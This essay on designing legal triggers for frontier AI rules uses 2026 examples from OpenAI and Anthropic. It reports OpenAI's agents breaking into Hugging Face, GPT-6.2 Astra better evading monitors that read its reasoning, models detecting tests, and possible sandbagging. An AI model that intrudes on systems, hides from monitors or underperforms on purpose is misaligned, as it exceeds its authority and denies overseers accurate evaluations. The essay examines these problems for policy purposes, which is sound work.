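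But OpenAI's agents had already broken into Hugging Face in July. The model mainly responsible wasn't Astra, which OpenAI later named as its first Critical model, so OpenAI hadn't rated the July model Critical. The trigger worked for Astra's customers, but OpenAI had set it too high, or measured too late, to prevent the year's most serious incident. OpenAI also paused training of its most capable models in September after further incidents, not because a model had crossed a threshold.

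Anthropic meets its research threshold when AI helps it make as much progress in one year as it would otherwise make in two, according to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), a newsletter article co-credited to a bot. Anthropic announced in a filing for its stock-market listing that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models. Zinner found no separate announcement on its website. The policy's plan for this stage includes recording critical development work, looking for suspicious behaviour by people and AI systems, and doing more security research. It also recommends stricter measures for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it can't commit to alone.

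Twenty days later, Amodei announced the 14-day wait. *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that, besides delaying its next training run, Anthropic had paused general releases of new frontier models until it got better at detecting misuse. These are substantial steps, and the threshold may have prompted some of them. But Amodei presented them as voluntary experiments, so Anthropic can drop them at any time.

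In this small sample, the companies did what their triggers required when that meant adding safeguards to a product, but Anthropic weakened the trigger that could have forced it to stop training. This is a fairly strong reason to put rules about stopping training into law, and a weaker reason to do the same for ordinary safeguards.

### When the test stops working

Tests can reach their ceiling, as METR's did in spring 2026 at tasks that take people about 16 hours. Suppose a law took effect when a model's task horizon reached 40 hours. If horizons double every four months, a model would go from 16 hours to 40 in a little over five months, and METR's current tasks couldn't reliably show when it crossed that threshold.

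Legislators can write a default into the law that requires a developer to act as if a model has a dangerous ability once tests can no longer rule it out. Anthropic treated Opus 4 this way, and OpenAI did the same with Astra in August. The default also applies to some harmless models, so it works best when the required response is a safeguard or a short delay.

Models may also detect that they are being tested. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (November 17, 2026), as quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of this awareness than GPT-6 Astra. It also reports that the new model was better in some tests at evading monitors that read its written reasoning. A model that detects a test could behave better than usual, making its safeguards look stronger than they are. It could also hide an ability by doing badly on purpose, which is known as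 sandbagging. Mowshowitz worries about sandbagging because the model's scores on one set of biology tests fell slightly, though a small drop is weak evidence of it.

Developers can make tests harder for models to recognise. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a simulation based on how OpenAI's staff use its coding tool, which should look more like real work. But nobody can be sure that a model has shown everything it can do. A law could let regulators rely on incidents and records of real use as well as test scores, so that one misleading test couldn't stop the rule from taking effect.

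### Danger before release

A rule triggered by a model's release comes too late if the danger starts inside the company, as it did with the Hugging Face break-in. Amodei would therefore require a risk assessment whenever a company starts training a frontier model or using it internally.

A speedup in research is harder to detect in time, because when a benchmark shows that models are improving faster, the research that improved them is already finished. Anthropic said in its stock-market filing that it had previously failed to identify a significant acceleration until after it occurred. Its August risk report put the speedup at less than twofold. METR calculated from the unredacted version that the figures implied a speedup of 1.97 times, and thought the company might plausibly have crossed the twofold threshold by July 15. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned against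 that view.

A trigger based on forecasts, like the one Anthropic used in November, can start sooner, but outsiders can't easily check a forecast. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish as saying that publishing the details would give rivals a roadmap for going faster. That is a good reason to withhold the details from the public, but not from a regulator. Bank examiners routinely see confidential accounts, and an AI agency could have similar access to a company's evidence and decide for itself whether the company had crossed the threshold.

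### Who can rewrite the rule

People get used to things that once alarmed them. *Retroactive If-Then Commitments*, a forum post, imagines the triggers that people might have written in 2020, such as an AI that appears to deceive its developers or only pretends to share their goals. It argues that models have already done these things or come close, so companies should pause now.

That warning about shifting standards is fair, but it also shows how hard it is to choose a good trigger years ahead. A fairly weak chatbot can appear deceptive, so a law that halted all development whenever one did would have stopped many harmless models. Officials need some power to correct a bad trigger, but it is difficult to give them that power without letting the companies use it to avoid a good one.

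A company can't change a trigger written into a statute on its own, but it can lobby the legislature to change it. Colorado passed a law on high-risk AI systems in May 2024, to take effect in February 2026. In August 2025, before any company had to comply, legislators postponed it to June 2026. That law's trigger was a date, but legislators could also postpone a rule triggered by a capability threshold as models got close to it. By then, companies would know exactly which products the rule would stop and would have a strong reason to lobby against it.
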